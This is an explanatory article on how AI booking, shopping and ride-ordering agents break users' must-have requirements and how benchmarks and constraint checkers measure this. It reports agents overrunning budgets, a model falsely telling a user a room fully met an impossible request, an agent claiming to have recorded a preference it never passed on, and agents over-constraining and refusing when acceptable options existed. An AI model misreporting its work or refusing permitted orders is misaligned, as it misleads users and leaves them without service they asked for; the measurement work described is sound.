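# How AI agents break must-have requirements when booking, shopping and ordering rides, and how it is measured

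## Agents that book, buy and order rides

A tool-using language agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out tasks for a person. The model can call tools, which are functions that do things like search a hotel database, read a product page, estimate a fare or place an order. Companies and researchers build these agents to book rooms and flights, buy goods and order rides. The user describes the order in ordinary language, and the agent searches, compares options and fills in the forms.

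An agent can complete a booking or order without any visible error and still choose the wrong option. Suppose a user asks for a non-smoking room in Lyon for Friday and Saturday night, at no more than €140 a night, with breakfast if possible. The agent books a non-smoking room at €165 a night because it includes breakfast and has excellent reviews. Breakfast was optional, but the price limit was a must-have requirement, a condition that the chosen option has to meet whatever its other merits. Researchers also call this a hard constraint.

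### One request, step by step

The language model receives the user's message and a description of each tool. The model can only produce text, so to act, it writes a short structured instruction that names a tool and fills in the inputs, for example a hotel search with the city, dates and number of guests. The program around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the agent completes the order or stops.

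The Lyon request has several conditions in one sentence, and the agent has to separate them before it can search well. The search returns a list of hotels with names, prices and perhaps ratings. The smoking rule may appear only on individual room pages, so the agent has to open several and check each room against the request.

Agents sometimes buy a product without selecting the required size. In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave people and trained agents the same shopping instructions in a simulated online store. One instruction asked for white blackout shades 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. The human shopper looked at one product, searched again with shorter wording, opened a second product and selected the 66-by-66 size before buying. The agent searched once, opened one product and bought it without selecting a size.

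If a request leaves something open, the agent can ask the user, but unnecessary questions make the conversation less efficient. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) at DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, tried to measure this effect in *RideWay*, a test of agents that order rides. Annotators read pairs of successful conversations about the same task and marked which one was more efficient. An unnecessary extra message to the user counted against a conversation about twice as much as an unnecessary extra tool call. This ratio is rough because most of the labels came from a single annotator. When two conversations differed only in the number of tool calls, the votes split evenly, 11 to 11. Han and colleagues explain that some extra calls are useful. An agent that looks up the travel time to several pickup points makes more calls than one that guesses, and is more likely to keep to what the user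 wanted. This is a reason for designers to let agents look things up freely but limit their questions to the user.

Placing an order changes a record, while the steps before it only read information. The *RideWay* agents have 18 read tools and 8 write tools, which create, alter or cancel a ride. A mistake costs the user nothing until the agent calls a write tool, but after that the user may owe money.

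*PrivacySkills* (2026), a study of how agents choose their information sources, includes the record of an agent's call to a ride-booking program. The agent ordered a car for two passengers from Haneda Airport to a hotel in Tokyo, giving the program the flight number, date, pickup point and a maximum fare of 9,500 yen. The program returned a confirmation with a ride number, a pickup time of 18:55 and the same fare cap, and the agent reported these details to the user. The booking software could in principle enforce the price limit because the order had a field for it, but a condition without a field, such as a quiet street, depends entirely on the agent choosing well.

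### What the services share and where they differ

When booking, shopping or ordering a ride, an agent has to choose among similar options, meet several conditions at once and place an order that costs money. The conditions are hard to meet for different reasons in each task.

In travel, the choices depend on one another. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains requests for trips of three, five and seven days, covering one, two and three cities respectively. A single budget applies to the whole trip, so an agent can choose a flight, a hotel and a restaurant that each look affordable and still exceed it. Some lodgings also require a minimum number of nights, and changing the date in one city moves every later booking.

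Shopping involves far larger catalogues. The WebShop store holds 1.18 million products taken from Amazon, with more than 840,000 distinct options such as sizes and colours. An agent must choose the right options as well as the right product, because the right shoe in the wrong size does not meet the request. The human experts in that study outperformed the trained agents by the widest margin on options.

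A ride order usually involves only a few car types, but the user may already be standing at the kerb, which limits how much an agent can check before it answers. Ning, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DiMA*, tried larger language models in the assistant that DiDi runs in its app. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, gave slightly better results but took about 25 seconds to respond, compared with 3.9 seconds for the existing system, so DiDi kept the faster models.

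### DiDi's ride assistant

DiMA, an assistant for ordering rides, has been live in the DiDi app since May 2024. When a user asks for a ride, it uses a map search to find the destination and another tool to find the user's current location. A time calculator turns a phrase such as "next Friday" into an exact date. Ning and colleagues added this tool because general language models of the time got departure times right in fewer than 80% of requests and arrival times in fewer than 60%. A route planner then returns the distance, the duration and the available car types with their prices. The assistant uses these results to prepare an order, and for an immediate ride the user presses a "Confirm" button to send it.

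Before the assistant replies, another language model compares the order with the user's latest message and chooses the type of reply. That model's instructions include a worked example about price. A user who has asked for a ride to Tsinghua University adds "Prefer within 20 dollars". The order lists four car types, and both Discounted Express at $18.40 and Express at $22.40 are still selected, so the rider could end up in the more expensive car. The correct output in the example flags the order as an error because Express costs more than $20.

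The example shows that the designers expected an order to depart from a stated price and placed a check between the order and the reply. It is not a recorded failure, and it doesn't show how often such orders occur. Its wording is also ambiguous, because "prefer" suggests a wish while "within 20 dollars" sounds like a limit, and an agent has to choose one reading.

Ning and colleagues also describe a conversation in which the user wanted a ride for less than $40, but every available ride cost more. The assistant proposed one of these rides, explained that it could not meet the price limit and asked the user to confirm, which the user did. The ride exceeded the original limit, but the user knew this before paying, unlike a user whose agent books an over-budget ride without telling them.

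In about two months of real use, human annotators judged the order information correct in roughly 94% of individual exchanges and throughout 87% of conversations. This judgment covered locations, times, car type and price together, so neither figure measures violations of must-have requirements alone. The gap between the figures matters because one wrong exchange can spoil an order.

### Benchmarks and simulated environments

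Agents' mistakes are hard to count on live services because prices change from minute to minute, test orders cost money, and nobody has written down which option would have been right. Researchers therefore rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that anyone can compare how different agents do on the same work.

Tests of agents that place orders usually run in a simulated environment, which is a software copy of a shop, an airline or a ride app with its own database and tools. The agent searches and orders as it would on the real service, but its actions change only the test database. Many environments also simulate the customer, using a second language model that follows a written script.

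In 2022, WebShop made it possible to score a finished purchase automatically. Each instruction contains a list of product attributes, a list of options and a price limit. The score is essentially the share of these that the purchase satisfies, reduced if the agent bought the wrong type of product. One instruction describes sneakers with two attributes (suitable for rainy weather and soft-soled), one option (black and blue) and a price limit (less than $90). A pair that matches everything except the price would score three out of four, or 0.75. The average score therefore treats a broken price limit as a small deduction, but WebShop also reports a stricter success rate that counts only perfect scores.

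In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave the user's needs a category of their own. *TravelPlanner* lists budget, room type, room rules, cuisine and means of transport as hard constraints, and a script checks each of them separately from common-sense matters such as not visiting the same attraction twice. Twenty graduate students wrote reference plans for the 1,225 requests, so every request has at least one plan that meets all the conditions. The researchers then reset each budget using the cost of the human plan, because a generous budget would have let too many plans pass. The best agent, running on GPT-4, met every condition in 0.6% of the test requests, but that result comes from an early generation of models. The test also covers only written plans. The agent receives the whole request at the start, never talks to a user and orders nothing.

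*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test from the company Sierra, added conversation and real changes to records. The agent handles customer service for an online retailer or an airline and is given a document of company rules. A language model plays the customer. After the conversation, software compares the final database with the one a correct agent would have left, regardless of the steps the agent took. This works because the designers wrote each task to have only one correct final database, but it depends on their having recorded that database correctly.

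The 2025 tests focused more on the customer's own conditions. *VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025), from the Chinese delivery and services company Meituan, drops the company rulebook and sets tasks in food delivery, in-store services and travel. It mixes options that meet every condition with distractors, which fail at least one. The simulated customer mentions requirements gradually, and some only when the agent asks. An agent passes a task only if it satisfies every item on the task's checklist, so breaking a price limit now fails the whole task instead of only lowering the score.

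*COMPASS* (2025) separately measures whether a travel plan meets the user's hard constraints and how well it satisfies the preferences used to rank the plans that do. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) uses requests from real travellers and includes some that the agent cannot solve, to test whether the agent recognises them.

More recent tests cover longer interactions with the user. *Trip+* (2026) uses 153 travel conversations with 570 user messages and applies rules to check whether the agent still respects earlier requests after the user makes new ones. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) covers the same service areas as its predecessor but requires the agent to infer preferences from a long history of interactions. In many of *RideWay*'s 58 tasks, a condition is missing at first or the trip changes midway. The best of 24 models completed 87.4% of its attempts. *First Things First* (Ju, Xu and colleagues,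 2026) presents FTF-Bench, which applies the distinction between must-haves and wishes to screenshots from shopping, booking and ride or map apps.

### Broken requirements, broken policies and tool errors

An agent can fail a task in one of these tests without ignoring the customer. The conference version of the τ-bench paper, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), gives examples.

In one retail task, a simulated customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably powered by an AC adapter rather than a battery or USB. Only one lamp in the inventory fit, but the agent picked another, and the customer approved the exchange without checking the details. Every step was technically valid and the shop's rules allowed the exchange, but the agent failed to meet the customer's request. If the customer had called the lower brightness or the power source essential, a lamp without it would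 have broken a must-have requirement. Approval based on the agent's own faulty recommendation does not correct such an error.

A company policy is a rule that the business imposes, whether or not the customer knows about it. The airline in τ-bench does not allow changes to basic economy tickets. When a traveller asks for one, the agent has to refuse, though it may offer to cancel a ticket bought within the past 24 hours and book a new one. An agent that changed the ticket anyway would give the traveller what they asked for but fail the task. Breaking a policy can also stop the customer from getting what they asked for. The retailer in τ-bench allows only one exchange per order, and its procedure is to list every item the customer wants to exchange first. In one conversation the agent skipped that step and exchanged a single item, so the customer could not exchange the second.

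Agents depend more on the written policy for airline tasks than for retail tasks. When the researchers removed the rulebook from the agent's instructions, the success rate of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks. A low airline score may therefore reflect a poor grasp of airline rules more than a failure to respect the traveller's conditions.

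A plain tool error occurs when the call itself is faulty. For example, the agent might enter a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, and the software returns "Error: payment not found". It might also invent an order number. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, made about two calls with non-existent identifiers per retail task, while GPT-4o made about one every two tasks.

A single success rate combines different kinds of failure. Yao and colleagues manually reviewed 36 failed retail conversations and attributed about 55% to wrong details in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer. Another 25% came from decisions that broke the shop's rules or procedures, and 19% from requests that the agent only partly completed. Even the first group includes errors that don't break a must-have requirement, such as a miscalculated total.

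A faulty tool call often produces an error message, and the agent can then try again. Businesses can build some of their policies into the booking software, so that it rejects forbidden orders. But a hotel's system will accept a €165 booking and return an ordinary confirmation unless the agent has passed on the user's €140 limit in a form the system can enforce.

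## Must-have and nice-to-have requirements

To let software enforce the €140 limit on the Lyon hotel, someone has to write the limit as a test that each room passes or fails. The test consists of an attribute, a comparison and a value, as in "price per night is at most €140". Nice-to-have requirements can also be written as tests. A room passes "breakfast included" or fails it, even though the user would accept a room without breakfast.

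Ju and colleagues build the definitions for FTF-Bench out of these tests. O is the set of all options on offer, R⁺ is the set of must-have requirements and R⁻ is the set of nice-to-have requirements. For any option o and requirement r, sat(o, r) is 1 if the option satisfies the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The feasible set S⁺ contains the options that score 1 on every must-have:

S⁺ = { o ∈ O : sat(o, r) = 1 for every r ∈ R⁺ }

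Choosing an option outside the feasible set S⁺ is a violation. Nice-to-haves do not appear in the formula, so they do not affect which options are in S⁺. They matter only for ranking the options when S⁺ has two or more. If S⁺ has one option, the agent should choose it, and if S⁺ is empty, no choice is acceptable.

A must-have can also be a prohibition. *Consilience* (2026), a study of groups of agents that reason together, sorts travellers' requirements into four tiers: must, prefer, avoid and reject. In its sample task, a traveller needs step-free access and refuses to fly. The refusal is a must-have with the test "the means of transport is not a flight".

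How essential a requirement is does not depend on how easy it is to check. *ATLAS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that search for nearby places, gives the example of someone who wants a nearby restaurant that is open now and has parking. It must be quiet, and the person would prefer it to be family-friendly and to cost around ¥60 a head. Quietness is essential but can only be established from reviews, while the price is a preference, even though it is a number that is easy to check. If one restaurant fails only on noise and another fails only on price, at ¥80 a head, both meet five of the six requirements, but only the second is acceptable.

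ATLAS-Bench is stricter than the basic definition in two ways. First, the agent needs evidence that every must-have is met. If the user requires a quiet restaurant, one whose reviews never mention noise does not qualify. A yes/no test doesn't cover missing information, and counting "unknown" as "no" is the cautious choice when the user is about to pay. Second, the agent has to tell the user about any nice-to-have that its recommendation doesn't meet.

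### The constrained-optimisation form

*COMPASS* expresses the same idea in the standard notation of economics and operations research:

minimise f(x) over all x ∈ X, subject to gᵢ(x) = cᵢ and hⱼ(x) ≥ dⱼ

Here x is one possible travel plan and X is the set of all of them. The equations cover must-haves that need an exact match, such as a check-in date, and the inequalities cover limits, such as a minimum hotel rating. A price ceiling of $500 also fits, because "price ≤ 500" is the same as "−price ≥ −500". The plans that meet all these conditions make up the feasible set, and f ranks only those plans.

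This form can handle wishes that a yes/no test cannot, such as "as cheap as possible". Whether a hotel meets that wish depends on what the other hotels cost. In 154 of the 281 COMPASS tasks, the user wants to optimize one quantity, such as price or rating. In the other 127, the user gives a wish list of features, and the best feasible plan is the one with the most of them.

### A ride for four passengers

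Suppose four passengers need a ride that arrives by 14:00 and costs at most $40. They would prefer an electric car and a driver rated 4.8 or higher. The four passenger seats, arrival time and price are must-haves, while the electric car and driver rating are nice-to-haves. The app offers four rides.

| Ride | Power | Driver rating | Price | Arrival | Passenger seats | Requirements met | Must-have broken |
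|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Electric | 4.9 | $31 | 13:50 | 3 | 4 of 5 | Seats |
| B | Petrol | 4.6 | $38 | 13:55 | 4 | 3 of 5 | None |
| C | Electric | 4.9 | $46 | 13:45 | 4 | 4 of 5 | Price |
| D | Electric | 4.8 | $22 | 14:20 | 4 | 4 of 5 | Arrival |

B is the only ride that gets all four passengers there on time and within budget, but it meets the fewest requirements overall and has neither of the features they hoped for. An agent that counts satisfied requirements would choose A, C or D, each of which violates at least one must-have requirement. It could be especially likely to choose D, which costs $16 less than B and has both preferred features.

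### Strict priority and weighted scores

Giving must-haves more weight guarantees that a feasible option beats an infeasible one only if each must-have outweighs all the wishes put together. If each satisfied wish adds 1 point and each satisfied must-have adds w points, B scores 3w. The other three rides each miss one must-have and meet both wishes, so they score 2w + 2. B therefore wins only if w is greater than 2. A third wish would raise that threshold from 2 to 3, so a weight that works for one request can fail for the next.

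Large weights also don't help when no option meets every must-have requirement. If B sells out, A, C and D tie for first place, and an agent that follows the score will book one of them. Scoring only ranks the options, so the agent still needs a separate test of whether the top one is acceptable.

*SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) scores plans on the user's wishes and checks must-haves separately. It stores a user's preferences in separate records for different parts of life, such as work and family. For each record that applies to the task, the score adds the weights of the priorities that a plan satisfies and subtracts a penalty for each soft constraint that it breaks. Each subtotal is divided by the record's rank, so the second most important record counts half as much as the first. A plan must also satisfy every hard constraint in every applicable record, and one that breaks any of them is incorrect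 "regardless of other merits". In one worked example, a user with a hard rule against flights that leave after 8 p.m. turns down a 9:30 p.m. departure even though it is $120 cheaper. Under a purely weighted score, a large enough saving would have justified the late flight.

*Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) tested whether language models keep to this order of priority. Each model had to plan a trip within a budget, and the user then added a wish, such as eating at a certain type of restaurant a given number of times "if possible". In all 134 scenarios, the budget was too low for even the cheapest plan that granted the wish, so the correct response was to keep to the budget and drop the wish.

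GPT-4o kept to the budget and left the wish unmet in only 10.4% of scenarios, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 5.2%. GPT-4o granted the wish and broke the budget in 59.0% of scenarios, and Llama in 61.9%. In the rest, the plan either met both conditions or failed both. The scenarios were meant to make meeting both impossible, so most of these plans probably broke the budget too. That would bring the share of plans that broke the budget to around nine in ten for each model.

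These figures call for caution because both models date from 2024 and wrote plans from a supplied list of prices instead of searching and booking. Oh and colleagues do not report checking whether a plan without the wish would have fitted the budget, so some of the overspending may have been unavoidable. Even so, the models went over budget to grant the wish at least five times as often as they stayed within budget without granting it.

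### When several rides are feasible

Suppose a fifth ride, E, appears. It is a petrol car with four passenger seats and a driver rated 4.9, costs $39 and arrives at 13:55. B and E are both feasible, so the agent has to use the wishes to choose between them. Assume the passengers care more about having an electric car than about the driver's rating.

FTF-Bench's formula filters the feasible set by each wish in turn, starting with the most important. If S₀ is the feasible set and r₍ₖ₎ is the k-th wish, each step keeps only the options that satisfy it:

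Sₖ = { o ∈ Sₖ₋₁ : sat(o, r₍ₖ₎) = 1 }

Neither B nor E is electric, so the first step removes both and leaves the set empty before the driver's rating is used. Applied literally, the formula therefore turns the most important wish into a must-have.

The prompt that Ju and colleagues gave the models contains a different rule. The model compares the options on the most important wish and moves to the next one if they tie. B and E tie on "electric" because both fail it, and E then wins on the driver's rating. (A heading in the prompt limits the rule to cases with more than two candidates, but the instructions below it apply whenever more than one product qualifies.)

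An example in the same prompt also shows the mismatch. One product satisfies wishes 1, 2 and 3, and another satisfies wishes 1, 2, 4 and 5. According to the prompt, the first product is the right choice because wish 3 ranks above wishes 4 and 5. The formula leaves only this product after the third step, then removes it in the fourth. The two rules agree if the program skips any wish that would remove all the remaining options.

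COMPASS counts wish-list items, so it would choose the other product, which has four rather than three. Weighting the items can produce either result. Equal weights give the same result as counting, while weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 give the first product 28 points and the second 27, which matches strict priority. A user could reasonably want either method, and the request often does not make clear which. An agent that picks B over E has made a poorer choice but has not committed a violation, because violations depend only on the must-haves.

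### Approximate amounts and prices before fees

The definition assumes that each requirement has a clear test and is clearly either a must-have or a nice-to-have, but real requests are often less clear. For example, "about $200" has no exact cut-off. A room at $205 probably passes and one at $300 probably doesn't, but it is unclear whether one at $225 passes.

One solution is to treat approximate amounts as wishes, as ATLAS-Bench does with "around ¥60". A quiet restaurant at ¥80 is then acceptable if the agent points out the higher price. *MAESTRO* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot for booking cinema tickets, uses a more general rule. The chatbot records each preference as hard or soft, treating "must", "only", "need" and similar words as signs of a hard preference, and "prefer", "ideally", "want" and similar words as signs of a soft one. It treats ambiguous cases as soft.

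Wording is only a rough guide to whether a requirement is a must-have. In DiDi's example message "Prefer within 20 dollars", the word "prefer" suggests a wish, although its designers treated the amount as a limit. Similarly, a user who writes "I want a car for the four of us" needs a car with enough seats for all four passengers, even though "want" sounds optional.

Whether it is safer to treat an unclear limit as hard or soft depends on who makes the final choice. In MAESTRO, users see the options and pick one at each stage, so they can reject a ticket that costs too much. An agent that orders on its own could spend money without the user's agreement if it treats the limit as soft. Treating it as hard is safer for such an agent, because a needless refusal wastes some of the user's time but no money.

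Asking the user is often better than either default. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed eight travellers, who also tried two AI planning tools, and nine professional travel agents. The professionals treated broad or ambiguous terms as a reason to start a conversation. But the travellers sometimes could not have given a precise answer at the start. One knew roughly what kind of hotel she liked but could not turn that into keywords or filters, and preferred to browse until she recognised it.

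Even an exact price limit can leave unclear which price it applies to. Suppose the ride app adds a $3 booking fee at the end. B's advertised price of $38 is within the limit, but the passengers would pay $41. *Trip+* compares the user's limit with the total cost of the plan. That is the natural reading unless the user has said otherwise, since a budget is normally a limit on what the person pays.

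An agent can also treat the budget as a must-have and still check the wrong number against it. Flex-TravelPlanner lists costs per person per night, but the budget covers the whole trip. A room listed at $50 costs a group of four $400 for two nights, so the agent should compare $400 with the budget, not $50.

### Requirements inferred from a profile

Many agents have access to a stored profile or past orders, and if these show that a traveller usually spends little, the agent could infer a budget that the traveller never mentioned. *Trip+* gives agents a profile with a budget range but does not count the range as a hard constraint unless the user states an explicit limit. Without one, spending affects only the soft-preference score. For a traveller who is careful with money, for example, one expensive meal halves the score on the relevant rule, and two reduce it to zero.

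One reason for this is that a profile describes what someone usually does, and people spend more on some trips than on others. Zhang and colleagues use profiles to write the ATLAS-Bench requests, but they score an agent only on requirements that it can infer from the request, the time and the user's location. *RealWorldShop* (2026) similarly instructs its shopping agent to let constraints from the current session override long-term preferences.

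However, a profile can contain binding facts about the trip as well as habits, which only suggest what the user would like. Trip+ counts firm facts about who is travelling, such as the number of people, among its hard constraints. A child in the party needs a seat even if the user doesn't mention the child in the request.

### Requirements that change or conflict

Users often add, revise or withdraw requirements during a conversation. *Trip+* handles this with a running set of hard constraints. If Hₜ is the set after the user's t-th message, then

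Hₜ = (Hₜ₋₁ ∪ added constraints) \ removed constraints

where the backslash means "without". Anything that the user does not remove stays in force. In an example from Flex-TravelPlanner, a solo traveller starts with a budget of $1,700, then asks for non-smoking accommodation and finally lowers the budget to $1,500. The last message removes one limit and adds another, while the non-smoking rule remains. A $1,600 plan that was feasible a moment earlier is now a violation. Oh and colleagues describe this kind of revision but tested only added requirements, so that every task would remain solvable.

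The *RealWorldShop* instructions require the agent to discard any product that no longer satisfies a hard constraint after the user updates it. This covers tighter limits, but the agent should also reconsider rejected options when the user loosens a limit. If the four passengers raise their limit from $40 to $50, ride C becomes feasible at $46. It is electric and its driver is rated 4.9, so it is now better than both B and E. An agent that deleted C from its list after the first search would miss it.

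Some requirements appear only when the user looks at actual options. One traveller whom Sun and colleagues interviewed was looking for child-friendly restaurants, and noise was not among her requirements until she read a review calling one restaurant the noisiest the reviewer had ever been to. She ruled it out because it would probably scare her child. Bookings also create requirements, because a booked flight fixes the dates on which the traveller needs a hotel. The study used a small convenience sample, so it cannot show how common such changes are, but it suggests that a test with a fixed list of must-haves covers only part of what an agent has to do for a real traveller.

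Two must-haves can also rule each other out. A travel agent told Sun and colleagues about clients who want to visit the Maldives but have only four days, much of which they would spend flying. In one FTF-Bench task, the user needs a room with one king-size bed that sleeps four. Some rooms have the bed and others sleep four, but none meets both requirements. A model recommended a room with two double beds, a balcony and a partial ocean view, and told the user that the room fully met the request.

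The feasible set is empty here under this definition. Both requirements still hold, and only the user can relax either one. SimGuide's ranking of the user's records does not change this, since the ranks affect only the score for the wishes. A plan that breaks a hard family constraint is not allowed, even if work ranks high. The agent still has to decide whether to ask the user about relaxing a requirement or report that nothing fits.

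### Over-constraining

An agent can also make the opposite error and treat a preference as a requirement, which is called over-constraining. In another FTF-Bench task, the user needs a room for two at no more than $300 a night and would prefer a rating of at least 8.5. A model replied that no rooms met the requirements. Ju and colleagues give an example of a correct answer, in which the agent lists the three rooms that meet the price and capacity limits in order of rating.

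In the ride example, an agent that insists on an electric car would reject both B and E and leave the passengers without a ride. This is not a violation, because the agent has ordered nothing that breaks a must-have, but it can lead to one. An agent that treats all five requirements as essential finds that every ride fails, and may then look for the ride that fails the fewest requirements. By that count, the three-seat car, the late car and the over-budget car rank level with E and ahead of B.

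A low violation rate can therefore be misleading by itself, because an agent that refuses every request never breaks a must-have. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 configurations and reported both a constraint satisfaction rate and how often each found an acceptable place when one existed. The constraint satisfaction rate credits an agent for the requirements it satisfies, but only in recommendations that are acceptable overall. GPT-6-Luna had the highest rate, at 71.5%, but found an acceptable place for only 67.3% of the requests that had one. GLM-5.3 had a rate of only 56.9% but found an acceptable place for 85.3% of those requests.

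Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-6-Luna's low success rate to its reluctance to relax preferences, which is over-constraining. They also found that it gathered limited evidence and rarely changed its search strategy, and suggest that this may explain its many refusals. An agent can return nothing because it stopped searching too early or because it rejected a good option that lacked a nice-to-have feature, so the number of refusals alone does not show how much the agent over-constrained.

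## How a constraint checker detects a violation

A constraint checker compares the option an agent chose with the user's must-haves and reports any that the option fails. For the €140 limit on the Lyon room, comparing the two numbers is trivial, but it is difficult to determine the limit the user meant and the price the user will pay.

### From an order to a list of failed requirements

The checker starts with a list of must-haves, each stored as a field, an operator and a value. The Lyon request produces four entries, for the city, the nights, the smoking rule and the price. Breakfast was only a wish, so it is not on the list.

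Next, the checker has to identify exactly what the agent chose. One hotel can sell several types of room with different prices and cancellation terms, so the hotel's name is not enough. *COMPASS* gives every offer in its database an identifier that specifies the hotel, room type, dates and number of guests, or the flight number and booking class. After a validation tool confirms that the identifiers exist, the agent submits them with its message to the user. Without them, the checker would have to infer the chosen offer from the agent's wording.

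The checker then reads the attributes from the database record and ignores the agent's own description, which can be wrong. In a sample conversation in *VitaBench*, a simulated customer asked for a restaurant table for six, preferably near the accessible pathway. The agent told the customer that it had noted the seating preference, but its booking call contained only the restaurant, the time, the number of people and the customer's ID. The seating was only a preference, so the booking was not a violation. If it had been a must-have, a checker that relied on the agent's message would have missed the violation.

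Some fields require a calculation. To compare a hotel with a trip budget, *COMPASS* divides the number of guests by the room's capacity, rounds up to get the number of rooms, and multiplies that by the nightly price and the number of nights. Five guests in double rooms need three rooms, so two nights at $100 per room per night cost $600.

The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
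check(order_id, must_haves):
    record = look up order_id in the database
    if there is no record: report "no such option" and stop
    for each (field, operator, value) in must_haves:
        actual = read or calculate the field from the record
        if actual is missing:
            report the field as "unknown"
        else if the test "actual operator value" is false:
            report the field as "failed"
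```

For the room that the agent booked in Lyon, the checker would produce these results:

| Field | Test | Value in the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | = Lyon | Lyon | Passed |
| Nights | = Friday, Saturday | Friday, Saturday | Passed |
| Smoking allowed | = no | no | Passed |
| Price per night | ≤ €140 | €165 | Failed |

A checker is more useful if it names the failed field instead of reporting only pass or fail, because researchers can count broken price limits separately from wrong dates, and an agent that receives the result can identify what to fix.

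### Listing every feasible option

The pseudocode examines one order at a time. *COMPASS* also works out in advance which answers are acceptable. It writes each must-have as a filter in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A solver first turns flexible requests into specific ones, for example by turning "any weekend in August" into a list of dates. It then removes every combination of hotel, flight and park permit that fails a filter. The remaining combinations are the feasible set, and *COMPASS* scores an answer by looking up its identifiers in that set.

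In one task, a solo hiker wants six nights with air conditioning within 40 km of Death Valley National Park in August 2025, for at most $1,400. Fifty-one packages meet the task's requirements, and the cheapest costs $1,062.60. Another task, a trip for two from Los Angeles to Arches National Park, has 19,589 packages that qualify. The full list of qualifying packages shows whether a task has a solution and how good the agent's choice was.

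This method needs a complete database that doesn't change during the test, so it is hard to apply to live booking sites. It can also miss violations, depending on how the scoring software treats multiple answers. In the 142 hotel-only tasks, out of 281 in total, an agent may recommend up to three hotels, and the software scores only the best one. An agent could therefore pass with two hotels that break a must-have, as long as the third does not.

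*COMPASS* also uses the checker during the conversation. A language model plays the customer, with instructions not to look for violations itself. Instead, code checks the recommendation and passes the result to the model. Half of the simulated customers are attentive and complain about any failure. Human annotators reviewed 198 of the customers' messages and found a constraint-checking error in one (0.5%).

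### A separate test for each condition

Each script in TravelPlanner checks one type of condition, so any failure can be traced to a particular rule. For instance, the budget script adds up the costs of the trip, while the room-rule script checks only the lodging. The scripts don't need a list of every acceptable plan, which would be impractical because trips of up to a week have far too many possible plans to list.

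*WorldTravel* (2026), a travel-planning test from ByteDance, applies the same approach to itineraries in which one booking limits the next. Each condition has a function that returns 1 if the itinerary meets it and 0 if it does not. For two consecutive activities i and j, the timing function tests whether

sⱼ ≥ fᵢ + τᵢⱼ + δⱼ

Here sⱼ is when the second activity starts, fᵢ is when the first ends, τᵢⱼ is the travel time between them, and δⱼ is how early the traveller has to arrive. A visitor who leaves one museum at 12:00, travels for 15 minutes and needs 30 minutes for security at the next cannot start there before 12:45. The requirement still has a field, an operator and a value, but the value depends on another part of the plan.

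An order can pass one of these functions and fail another. In a Berlin example, a museum offers entry at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00 and closes at 18:00, and the traveller wants a thorough visit of at least four hours. A 16:00 booking uses a valid entry time, but the visit would either be too short or run past closing, so only 14:00 passes every test.

Separate tests also let a checker report both the share of tests failed and the share of itineraries that pass every test. When *WorldTravel* supplied the travel information as text, GPT-5.2 failed about 22% of the hard tests on average, but only 33% of its itineraries passed all of them. The second figure matters more to a traveller, since one missed entry time can ruin the day.

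Both scores depend on which conditions the designers classified as hard. In *WorldTravel*, the hard constraints cover only timing. Hotel choice is a soft constraint even if the user named one, so an itinerary with the wrong hotel can still count as feasible, although most users would say it breaks a must-have requirement.

*Trip+* also uses fixed rules. It writes each requirement in structured form first, then generates the user's message from it and discards any message that leaves out an important detail. The checker therefore never has to work out the requirements from ordinary language.

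Before checking a plan, *Trip+* tests whether the agent should have produced one. If the agent should have asked a question or reported that nothing fits, the software marks the response as the wrong type and skips the checks on the plan. An agent that proposes an over-budget trip when no affordable trip exists therefore fails, but its hard-constraint score does not drop. A checker that examined every plan would count the same trip as a violation, so violation rates from different tests may not be directly comparable.

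### Checking the final order and the steps behind it

A final-state check, like the one in τ-bench, examines only the order in the database at the end, while a trace check examines the agent's steps, including its tool calls and messages.

τ-bench accepts only one final database per task, so its method fails when several orders would satisfy the user. *CRAB-Bench* (Wang, Sivaraman and Li, 2026), which tests agents that book trips, instead checks the final database against each requirement. One example task is a three-night trip from Chicago to Pittsburgh with morning flights, a hotel of at least three stars and a total budget of $1,200. Any combination of bookings that meets these conditions passes.

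Wang and colleagues add two rule-based checks of the conversation. The first tests whether the bookings match what the agent told the user, including the flight's identifier and price. The second tests whether the conversation ended properly. For example, the agent should offer to transfer the user to a human if it could not finish, and it should not leave bookings pending. Suppose an agent quotes a hotel at $120 a night and books it at $150, but the whole trip still costs less than $1,200. The final order meets every must-have, but the attempt fails because the user agreed to a different price.

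With a cooperative simulated customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left a correct database in 76% of attempts but passed all the checks in only 52%. In 24% of attempts, the bookings met the user's requirements but the agent failed a conversation check. For Qwen3 Coder Next, the gap between the two rates was only two percentage points, mainly because fewer than half of its attempts ended with correct bookings. A final-state score and an overall pass rate can rank the same agents differently, and only the final-state score measures whether the bookings met the requirements.

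A trace check can also reveal when an agent met a requirement by luck, such as by booking a non-smoking room without looking up the smoking rule. The final order is correct, but the agent may get the next one wrong. However, a trace check that expects particular steps can fail an agent that reached a good order in an unusual way. The final state is better evidence of whether an order broke a must-have, and the trace helps explain why.

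### Model checking for hard rules

Some requirements concern the order of events in a plan, such as taking diabetes medication after meals, and cannot be expressed as a test on a single record. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses model checking, in which software goes through every state a system can reach and tests whether it obeys a set of logical rules. Engineers use model checking to verify things like robot behaviour and safety protocols.

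A U-Define user writes each requirement in ordinary language and marks it as hard or soft. A language model translates the hard ones into linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about time. In this notation, G means that something is always true, F means that it is true at some point, and U means that one thing stays true until another happens. A second language model turns the proposed plan into a series of states, and a model checker lists the rules that the plan breaks.

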